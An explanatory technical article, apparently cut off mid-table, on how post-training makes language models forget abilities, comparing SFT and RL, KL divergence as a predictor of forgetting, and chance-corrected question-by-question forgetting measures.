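# What Post-Training Erases from a Base Model, and Whether Comparing the Two Models Can Detect It

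## What post-training changes, and what to compare with what

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can do little but continue a piece of text. Companies and researchers then train it further to answer questions as an assistant, work through mathematics, or specialize in a field such as law or medicine. This further training changes the same stored numbers that hold what the model learned earlier, and it can unintentionally weaken abilities such as recalling facts, translating, judging how confident to be, or refusing dangerous requests. Forgetting means that the model does worse after training on something it used to do correctly, whatever the cause. To detect it, one compares the tuned model with an earlier copy, called the reference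 model, and the result depends a good deal on which earlier copy one picks.

### Weights, activations and output probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions in most current models, and they stay fixed once training stops. Activations are the vectors that the model computes at each layer and position while it reads an input, so they change with the prompt. The output probabilities are the final result of that computation.

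The usual measure of how much two models' outputs differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a tuned model with probabilities $Q_i$ and a reference model with probabilities $P_i$, it is $\sum_i Q_i \ln(Q_i/P_i)$. If a question has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 while the tuned model gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence of the tuned model from the reference is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30), or about 0.20. It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. Swapping their roles gives about 0.32, so a KL divergence is hard to interpret without knowing its direction.

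Both models in this example pick A, and a benchmark that scores only the top answer would record no change. But suppose A is right for 70% of questions like this one. Then the reference model's confidence was accurate, and the tuned model is badly overconfident. It has lost calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the model is right, at no cost in accuracy. (Some researchers also use KL divergence to predict forgetting.)

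### The stages and what each one optimises

Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the actual next token in the training text more probable. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on a fixed set of example answers for the model to imitate. Preference training makes whole answers more like the ones people chose over alternatives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those choices and scores the assistant's own samples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs of answers, without a second model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the model's sampled answers more likely to pass an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program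 runs.

After release, customers often tune the assistant further on their own documents or tasks, with the sole objective of doing well on those tasks. Many use low-rank adapters (LoRA) to save memory. They freeze each large weight matrix $W$, train two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and use $W + BA$ in place of $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. The assistant's behaviour can still change a lot, because adding $BA$ can alter every entry of the matrix.

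None of these objectives has a term for abilities outside the training data. If every training example is about contracts, an update that improves the model's answers about contracts but ruins its Portuguese gets the same score as one that improves those answers equally and doesn't affect its Portuguese.

Developers do add brakes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early assistant, out of the base model GPT-3. Their reinforcement learning stage maximised

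$$E\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y|x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{pretrain}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{RL}$ and $\pi^{SFT}$ are the probabilities under the model in training and under the SFT model it started from. The term with $\beta$ is a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. It is averaged over the prompts in the training set, so it doesn't directly discourage changes on other kinds of prompts. Only the last term, which mixes in ordinary pretraining text with weight $\gamma$, rewards the model for continuing to predict that text well.

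Recipes have since grown longer. Lambert describes DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, as the product of four rounds that alternate between imitation and reinforcement learning. Lambert also notes that the recipes for several 2026 models involve training a set of specialists, nine in the case of Kimi K3, and then teaching one final model to reproduce them all. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning in sequence, points out that every round can damage the results of earlier ones. It argues that forgetting must be measured across all the rounds, since a check on one can miss forgetting caused by the others.

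### From catastrophic forgetting to the alignment tax

The problem is older than language models. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the experiment that made it known, published by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. They trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it had learned them thoroughly, then on the 17 that involve a two. Within five trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network could not answer any of the old sums. People who learn a second list of word pairs, by contrast, forget the first list gradually. French attributes the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also allows it to generalise.

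Two later results in that literature are relevant to language models. McRae and Hetherington found that the interference disappeared if the network had first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain. That may be part of why pretrained language models tend to lose abilities gradually, while McCloskey and Cohen's network lost everything at once. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost, and often it took very little time. French adds that the forgetting was deeper in other cases.

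Current work draws the same distinction between suppressed and erased abilities. An ability is suppressed if it no longer shows in the model's outputs but the model still represents it and can regain it with little effort. It is treated as erased if prompting, brief retraining and probes (simple classifiers that read information off the activations) all fail to recover it, though other tests might still find it.

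For assistants, the problem came to be called the "alignment tax", meaning the ability a model loses when it is made helpful and safe. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used the term for a method that involves no training. They placed 4,600 words of sample conversations before each question. Small models did worse with this prompt than without it, and large ones did about as well either way.

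Training reduced performance more. Ouyang and colleagues reported the scores below for models with 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some counting and arithmetic. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm, and "few-shot" means the prompt includes worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 (base) | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
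| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, no examples (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the losses in few-shot performance, but a stronger KL penalty did not. In a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the penalty measured against the original GPT model and raised to 100 times its default, the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained and the reward fell sharply.

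In the two DROP rows, without examples the SFT model scores little more than half of what GPT-3 does, but with examples it scores slightly higher than GPT-3. So the SFT model can still answer these questions, but it responds differently when the prompt doesn't show the expected form of answer. F1 measures word overlap with a short target, so wordier replies may be enough to explain much of the drop. Kotha and colleagues reached a similar view by other means. According to the summary in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), they found that fine-tuning skews the model's inference about which task it faces but leaves its abilities in place. The few-shot losses under PPO are harder to explain this way, because the score fell even with examples in the prompt.

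*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) found little sign of the tax in Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue model. It reported a negligible loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and none on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. This is limited evidence against the tax, partly because the tests were different. The paper also rewrote the questions as dialogue and gave both Sparrow and its base model a dialogue prompt. Any loss caused by the dialogue format itself would have lowered both models' scores, so the comparison could not show it.

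### Choosing the reference model

A comparison can only reveal what the reference model still had. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) first tuned a model of 3 billion parameters on instructions, then applied RLHF, and defined the tax as the drop between those two points. That is a fair way to judge RLHF, but anything the instruction tuning had already destroyed does not appear. The DROP scores without examples show how much can hang on this. Measured from the SFT model, PPO cost 2.7 points. Measured from GPT-3, the assistant was down by 14.5. (Even the smaller figure is approximate, because the PPO runs started from a separately prepared SFT model with some pretraining text in its diet.)

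For lost knowledge and lost calibration, then, the right reference is the base model, the last version before any post-training. The comparison is awkward because assistants expect input in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that shows whether each message comes from the system, the user or the assistant, and where the reply should begin. Base models have usually had little or no training on those markers. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found that the official template for Google's Gemma 2 often "breaks the base model", and instead used a plain format with the words "User" and "Assistant" for both models. It was unclear whether this was the principled choice, since some of what is specific to the assistant may be active mainly on the removed markers.

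Even with a shared format, a base model and an assistant can have the same knowledge but present it in different styles. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, and Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. The assistant adds his dates in office and stops, while the base model continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Scoring the whole reply would mix differences in style with differences in knowledge. Sometimes no base model is available for comparison. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers of Qwen 3 32B never released its base model.

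To detect lost safety behaviour, a customer's tuned model has to be compared with the safety-trained assistant it started from. The base model never learned to refuse as an assistant does, so a tuned model that has lost half its refusals could still look like an improvement over it. Hou and colleagues cite evidence of such loss from TRACE, a benchmark on which training an aligned model on a sequence of new tasks eroded its safety behaviour along with its general ability.

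Finding out which training stage caused a loss requires a checkpoint from each stage, and several open projects publish these. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists series of checkpoints for OLMo-2 at four sizes and for other models, most of them running from the base model through SFT and DPO to the finished assistant. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release that also covers the intermediate phases of pretraining. A drop between two checkpoints shows where the loss occurred but not why, because the training data usually change along with the method. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting in models tuned for law and medicine, found that instruction tuning on example answers caused the worst losses in every group of abilities, while DPO caused little. To rule out the data as the reason, the team repeated DPO under matched training conditions, and forgetting stayed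 low, at 2.71%. The study also found losses well beyond knowledge, with the largest in robustness and default behaviour.

### What to compare

One can compare a model's weights, activations or outputs with those of a reference model. Subtracting one set of weights from the other requires no test questions and shows where training changed the model and how strongly, but billions of small differences reveal little about which ability was lost. Comparing activations requires prompts and can show that a model still carries information its answers no longer use, but the result can depend on when the probe was fitted. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a simple recall task through post-training and found that a probe fitted once and a probe refitted at every checkpoint gave different trajectories. A probe fitted at an earlier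 checkpoint can fail because training has since moved the information elsewhere in the model. Users see the outputs, but comparing them covers only the prompts that someone thought to try.

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a model between two checkpoints. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, which studied the insides of neural networks. Programmers review a new version of software by reading the "diff", the list of lines that changed, and a safety reviewer might likewise study how a model differs from one already in use. An early public account, the forum post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), describes model diffing as a systematic comparison "from the point of view of high-level concepts and abstractions" and suggests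 using it to follow a model through training.

Describing how post-training changed a model should be much easier than describing the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues cite several results in which tuned models kept most of the base model's mechanisms, and they hope this means that tuning makes only a small set of changes. It is uncertain how long this will hold. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, and its share in frontier models has been growing since.

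## Estimating the risk from the training method and the distance moved

Even before testing a model's old abilities, its developers can roughly estimate how much it may have forgotten from the training method they used and how far its outputs have moved from the reference model's. In most controlled comparisons, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model lose more of those abilities than reinforcement learning (RL) does, though the losses look similar in released models, whose recipes differ in many other ways. Lambert describes an extreme case from Chu and colleagues, who trained a model to follow written routes through city streets using absolute directions such as north and east. When it had to answer with left and right instead, the model chose 80.8% of steps correctly before this training, 91.8% after RL and 1.3% after SFT.

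### Why RL tends to stay close to the reference model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two training losses as

$$L_{SFT} = -E_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

$$L_{RL} = -E_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $\pi$ the model in training. In SFT the answers come from $\pi_\beta$, the fixed source of the examples. In RL the model samples the answers itself, so the training is "on-policy". The advantage $A$ is positive for answers that earn more reward than the model's other attempts at the same prompt, and negative for those that earn less. RL can therefore only reweight answers that the model already sometimes gives, while SFT can pull the model towards any answer.

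Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. RL that rewards any right answer takes probability away from C. If A and B keep their ratio, they end up at 0.86 and 0.14. SFT on a dataset whose author always wrote B heads for a probability of 1 on B. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference is 0.36 after RL and 2.30 after SFT. (Had the author written A six times as often as B, SFT would have ended up in the same place as RL.)

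Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one samples answers from a model and throws away the wrong ones, the distribution that remains is the closest to the model's own, in KL divergence, of all distributions that are always right. Each RL step moves the model towards that filtered distribution. Repeated steps converge to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

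where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^*$ the set of policies that are always right, and $\Pi$ the set that the model can represent. In other words, RL finds the nearest perfect policy.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The task must have a finite set of possible answers, a single step and a reward of either 1 or 0. The representable policies must form an exponential family (a class in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from a normalising term), and all of them must give every answer some probability. At least one policy must always answer correctly. Each training step must also fit the filtered distribution exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Two of these conditions contradict each other if any answer is wrong, because a policy that gives every answer some probability will sometimes choose the wrong one. The perfect policy therefore has to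 be understood as a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family. The theorem explains a tendency well but doesn't guarantee how a particular language model will behave. It also covers only answers to the new task, so the link to forgetting has to come from experiments.

### The experiments in RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small assistant, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models, and the researchers kept only those with the correct result. For RL they used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each sampled answer with others to the same prompt, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings to compare the best trade-off each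 method could reach between learning the new task and forgetting. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and the programming test HumanEval.

When the RL and SFT models performed equally well on the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all of their old scores, while the SFT models had lost a good deal. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on other tasks. In chemistry and tool use, the old scores held up better at first, then fell quickly as SFT approached high accuracy. Repeating SFT on the chemistry questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters produced the same trade-off at all three sizes. Results were similar for a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was tested on its old skill of opening and closing drawers.

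RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain this. The model trains on its own answers, and it learns to avoid the wrong ones. To separate the two, the team trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Learns from right answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from outside | SFT | SimPO |

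1–0 Reinforce preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO did about as badly as SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, also reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the reference model than the other two. So it mattered whether the model generated its own training answers, but penalizing incorrect answers made little difference.

Training a language model with RL hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so the team looked for the best predictor of forgetting in a toy task called ParityMNIST. They first trained a small three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. Any answer with the same parity as the digit counted as right, so for a picture of a 4, 0 and 8 were as correct as 4. The team then trained the network on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. One SFT dataset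 labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity.

The two SFT datasets led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when forgetting was plotted against the KL divergence on the digit images, the results for both datasets and for RL fell on a single curve. The toy setup is simple enough to calculate "oracle" labels, which are always right and keep the network as close as possible to where it started. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. In this setup, RL's advantage came entirely from which solution it reached, and SFT could reach an equally good or better one when trained on labels that led to it.

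The team compared KL divergence with other measures of change. Forward KL, $KL(\pi_0 \| \pi)$, averages over the reference model's answers, and reverse KL, $KL(\pi \| \pi_0)$, averages over the tuned model's. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

| Change measured in the toy | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
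| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L2 weighted by effect on outputs | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

Every number in this table comes from the toy experiment. In the language models, the fit between forward KL and forgetting had an $R^2$ of 0.71. That is still a strong relationship, but it comes from a single family of small models and leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating both quantities. People often quote the toy experiment's 0.96 without making this distinction, including Lambert in his textbook.

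We can also infer little about language models from the low scores for weights and activations, because the paper has no such table for them. It does compare activations in language models once, using random Wikipedia paragraphs and a similarity score that checks whether the same texts remain close neighbours. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL model scored 0.94 against the reference and the SFT model only 0.56. A measure of how texts relate to one another may well detect damage that a raw distance misses.

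### Competing explanations

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, SFT raised its score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4. RL raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues also credit on-policy data, but explain its effect differently.

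Their account compares the model with the ideal policy for the new task, $\pi^*$, whereas *RL's Razor* compares it with the starting model. The two are easy to confuse because both papers use the terms forward and reverse KL. The SFT loss equals $KL(\pi^* \| \pi)$ plus a constant, so SFT minimises that divergence. For RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the starting model $\pi_0$ with the probabilities of rewarded answers scaled up. Maximising the RL objective is then the same as minimising $KL(\pi \| \pi^*)$.

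In a simulation with bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that whether SFT or RL forgets more depends on whether the model has a separate curve for its old knowledge. When the model was a single curve centred on its old knowledge, RL forgot slightly more. To reach the same gain on the new task, SFT lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old knowledge and RL lost 0.70. The two objectives would lead one to expect this, because $KL(\pi^* \| \pi)$, which SFT minimises, is large if the model misses anything the target does, while $KL(\pi \| \pi^*)$, which RL minimises, can be small even if the model gives only one of the target's kinds of answer. When the model had two curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while RL moved the second curve and left the first almost untouched. Language models are presumably more like the model with two curves, since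 they can already do many things, but this is an analogy in one dimension. When the new target was further away, RL started to forget in the simulation as well.

One of their results suggests that starting from answers close to the model's own isn't enough if training then moves the model far away. In "Self-SFT", the reference model writes the training answers itself and a filter removes the wrong ones. By the argument in *RL's Razor*, no distribution containing only correct answers is closer to the reference model. Yet Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, more than the 28.9 it lost with answers from a larger model. Training probably overshot the filtered distribution. With only five samples per prompt and two passes through them, a model can learn to assign those particular answers a much higher probability than it did when it wrote them. Its KL divergence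 from the reference was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after RL.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, suggest that RL forgets less than SFT because it learns nothing from some prompts. If all of the model's attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO's advantages are zero and the weights don't change. SFT trains the model towards the written answer even if it already answers the question reliably or can't answer it. The researchers trained a vision-language model on seven tasks in turn. By the end, scores had fallen from their best by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 under GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed final accuracy, though training became unstable and needed restarts. Removing the written reasoning also made little difference.

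Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation, because REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compute advantages as GRPO does, also forgot little in most of their runs. But with a reward of 0 for wrong answers, REINFORCE doesn't learn from prompts where every sampled answer is wrong either, so their test doesn't rule out that half of the explanation. The bigger problem is that Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL. Their results also differ between RL algorithms. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model started at 47.5% with written reasoning, and finished at 48.3% after GRPO but 35.4% after ReMax. GRPO also learned much less than SFT on one task, questions about medical images, where it reached 41.3% and SFT reached 62.2%.

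In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the tasks Lai and colleagues used were too easy to retain. The datasets were two to seven years older than the model, whose pretraining data may have included similar material. On a sequence of tasks from 2025 with less familiar answers, Luo and colleagues found that standard RL also caused catastrophic forgetting.

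In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) present the most direct challenge to the on-policy explanation. They trained small student models to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities, varying one factor at a time: whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, the direction of the KL loss, and the learning rate ($1 \times 10^{-5}$ or $5 \times 10^{-5}$). At the lower rate, average performance on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the text. In a finer sweep of learning rates, training on the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting. With the forward KL loss, the lower rate did not reduce accuracy on the new task.

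That doesn't overturn *RL's Razor*, which swept similar learning rates for SFT and RL and still found a gap. Chen and colleagues also tried a lower rate for Self-SFT, which reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task even after ten passes through the data. The distillation study used students of at most 1.5 billion parameters and teachers from the same family, and a teacher's full probabilities are a gentler signal than a single written answer. On-policy data probably does help, but a badly chosen learning rate can matter more, so training only with RL is a weak reason to expect that a model has kept its abilities.

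### Making SFT more like RL

If SFT causes forgetting because its training answers are far from the model's own, training on closer answers should reduce forgetting with less compute than RL. Chen and colleagues tried "Iterative-SFT", in which the model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trains on the correct ones. It matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with mild forgetting or none. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also caused little forgetting.

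Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, removed the need to check answers. They run SFT once, save ten checkpoints along the way and have each one answer the training prompts. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on a mixture of those answers, with a quarter of the weight on the original examples. Here are some of the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where Math500 is a target task and the science exam ARC-Challenge measures forgetting:

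| Training | Math500 | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 46.6 | 66.9 |
| SFT | 58.4 | 42.3 |
| Self-SFT | 54.9 | 51.4 |
| TMS | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 58.9 | 66.7 |

TMS recovers almost everything that SFT lost, but it requires a second training run and ten rounds of sampling. It also did well on 3- and 8-billion-parameter models.

Another approach, which takes less compute, keeps the original answers but gives some of their tokens less weight. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes forgetting to "confident conflicts", tokens where the model is nearly certain of what comes next but the training example has something else. In one example, the model expects the word "ball" and has to learn "truncated icosahedron". Such tokens cause large updates. In a pilot experiment, the team ignored tokens in the lowest 15% for both the model's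 uncertainty and the probability it gave the required token, and forgetting nearly vanished. Their full method multiplies the loss on each token by the model's uncertainty at that point, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The full method prevented only part of the decline. After training on mathematics, the average general score of Qwen2.5-32B fell by 1.1 points instead of 3.2, and that of GLM4-9B by 3.9 instead of 6.0. Mathematics scores were within about a point of ordinary SFT. The method may also hinder corrections that a developer wants to make, because a fact the model confidently gets wrong is also a confident conflict.

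Diao and colleagues also tested SFT with a KL penalty, which reduced forgetting in a 4-billion-parameter model but left the two larger models slightly worse than plain SFT did. Luo and colleagues found that GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning on new tasks without preventing forgetting. Monitoring KL may be useful even where penalising it doesn't prevent forgetting.

### Measuring KL during training

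RL teams usually track reverse KL already. As Lambert explains, they sample answers from the model in training, compute the log-probability of each under both models and average the difference. Forward KL, the better predictor in the toy, needs answers from the reference model instead. One can sample these once, for a few hundred held-out prompts from the new task, and store them with their log-probabilities. At each checkpoint, the estimate is then

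$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log \pi_0(y_i|x_i) - \log \pi(y_i|x_i)\right], \qquad y_i \sim \pi_0$$

which requires no new sampling and no answer key. It works for SFT as well as RL.

The number has no universal scale. Chen and colleagues measured forward KL on 100 examples per task, and these are their figures for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with the average loss on other tasks in percentage points:

| Training | KL on MMLU | Loss elsewhere | KL on Countdown | Loss elsewhere |
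|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| SFT | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| RL | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

A KL of 3.0 went with a loss of 14 points on one task, while a KL of 34.9 went with a loss of less than one point on the other. Within each task, RL had by far the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL caused less forgetting. Across all their small models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. It must be weak partly because it pools tasks with such different scales, and dividing KL by the length of the answers might help. Model size also matters. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models learned grade-school mathematics under a wide range of settings, and their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, but less so in larger models.

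KL is therefore most useful for comparing checkpoints of the same model on the same task. If two checkpoints do equally well on the new task, the one with the lower KL is the safer choice. A sudden rise in KL during training is a good reason to lower the learning rate or go back to an earlier checkpoint. A high KL does not prove that the model has lost anything, because a harmless change in the format of its answers also raises KL. KL also does not show which ability is at risk.

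A low KL is easier to misread because it describes only the prompts measured, and the model may have changed far more on others. Luo and colleagues prove a bound on forgetting, but it depends on the KL measured on prompts from the old task. The KL on prompts from the new task can be used instead only when the two tasks are similar. The average can also be low even if the model changed a lot on a few prompts. If the KL is 5 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, the mean is 0.05.

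KL is therefore worth measuring on other prompts too, including requests the model should refuse and prompts in languages it should still speak. Even on these prompts, a low KL doesn't rule out a large drop in the score. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and answers have at most $H$ tokens, the score can change by at most $\sqrt{HD/2}$, where $D$ is the average KL per token. With 200 tokens and a KL of 0.001 per token, this bound allows a drop of up to 32 percentage points.

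## Measuring lost knowledge question by question

KL divergence measures how much a model's output probabilities have changed, but it doesn't identify which questions the model can no longer answer. Developers have to find those by asking the base and post-trained models the same questions. Most then compare only average scores, where new right answers offset lost ones. A model that forgets 90 of the tested facts and learns 90 others gets the same score, although anyone who relied on the forgotten facts is worse off.

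### Counting losses and gains separately

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon and colleagues count the two kinds of change separately. Let $a_i$ be 1 if a model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ questions, forgetting $F$ is the share that were right before training and wrong after it. Backward transfer $BT$ is the share that went the other way:

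$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{pre}=1 \wedge a_i^{post}=0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{pre}=0 \wedge a_i^{post}=1\}$$

The average score changes by $BT - F$, so it stays level however much the model forgets, as long as it gains equally.

On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. Random picks are wrong $k-1$ times for every time they are right, so a model with accuracy $\bar{a}$ must have guessed correctly on a share $(1-\bar{a})/(k-1)$ of the questions. Multiplying that by the share of wrong answers after training gives the forgetting to expect from chance, which they subtract:

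$$F_{chance} = \frac{1-\bar{a}^{pre}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar{a}^{post}), \qquad F_{true} = \max(F - F_{chance},\, 0)$$

The chance term for gains is the same number, and $BT_{true}$ is $BT$ minus that number, again with a floor of zero. A model can't forget more than it knew, so under the same assumptions the most it can forget is $F_{max} = (k\,\bar{a}^{pre}-1)/(k-1)$.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each:

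| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The average falls by only 2 points, from 80% to 78%. A reviewer might well dismiss that as noise, since McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, gives a p-value of about 0.11 when 90 answers change from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right. But raw forgetting is 9%. Expected chance forgetting is (0.20/3) × 0.22, or about 1.5%, so corrected forgetting is 7.5% and corrected gains are 5.5%. The model originally knew about 73% of the answers, so it has lost roughly a tenth of what it knew.

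(Harmon and colleagues give an example of their own, in which accuracy on a four-option test drops from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. They put the corrected figure at about 6%, but their formula subtracts (0.20/3) × 0.30, or 2%, and so gives 8%.)

The formula probably subtracts too little. It assumes that a question the model guessed correctly is no more likely than any other to be wrong after training. But unless training teaches the model the answer, a fresh guess will be wrong three times out of four. In the example, the formula implies that about 15 of the roughly 67 correct guesses would turn wrong, but with fresh guesses 50 would. Forgetting beyond chance would then be only 4%.

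How much this matters depends on whether the two models guess independently, and closely related models may often make the same guess. The noise left after correction can be small. Harmon and colleagues suspect that RL training hardly changed INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, and its corrected loss and gain were 1.3% and 1.4%. A more direct way to measure the noise is to run the reference model twice with different random seeds and count how many answers change.

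Guessing is much less of a problem when questions have no answer options. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the identifiers of 800 terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology. The identifier for "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739. They always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling didn't affect the results either. Before training, the model answered 43 of the 800 correctly. They trained it on half of the terms for 20 passes and tested it after each pass.

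Of the 43 facts the model had known, it later got 24 wrong at least once, though it may have recovered some of them. For known facts in the training set, the risk of this was about a tenth of the risk for those left out. Of the 379 left-out terms that the model initially got wrong, it got 22 right at some point. It had known only 21 of the left-out terms at the start, so gains of this size could hide heavy losses in the average score. If a customer needs the model to keep certain facts, it is a good idea to include them in the training data as well as in the test.

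### What released models lost

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to almost 30 pairs of models from before and after a training stage. They used 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks, with close to 100 subject areas, and sorted the questions into nine groups. Here are the overall results for some of the pairs, as percentages of all questions after the correction for chance:

| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
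|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
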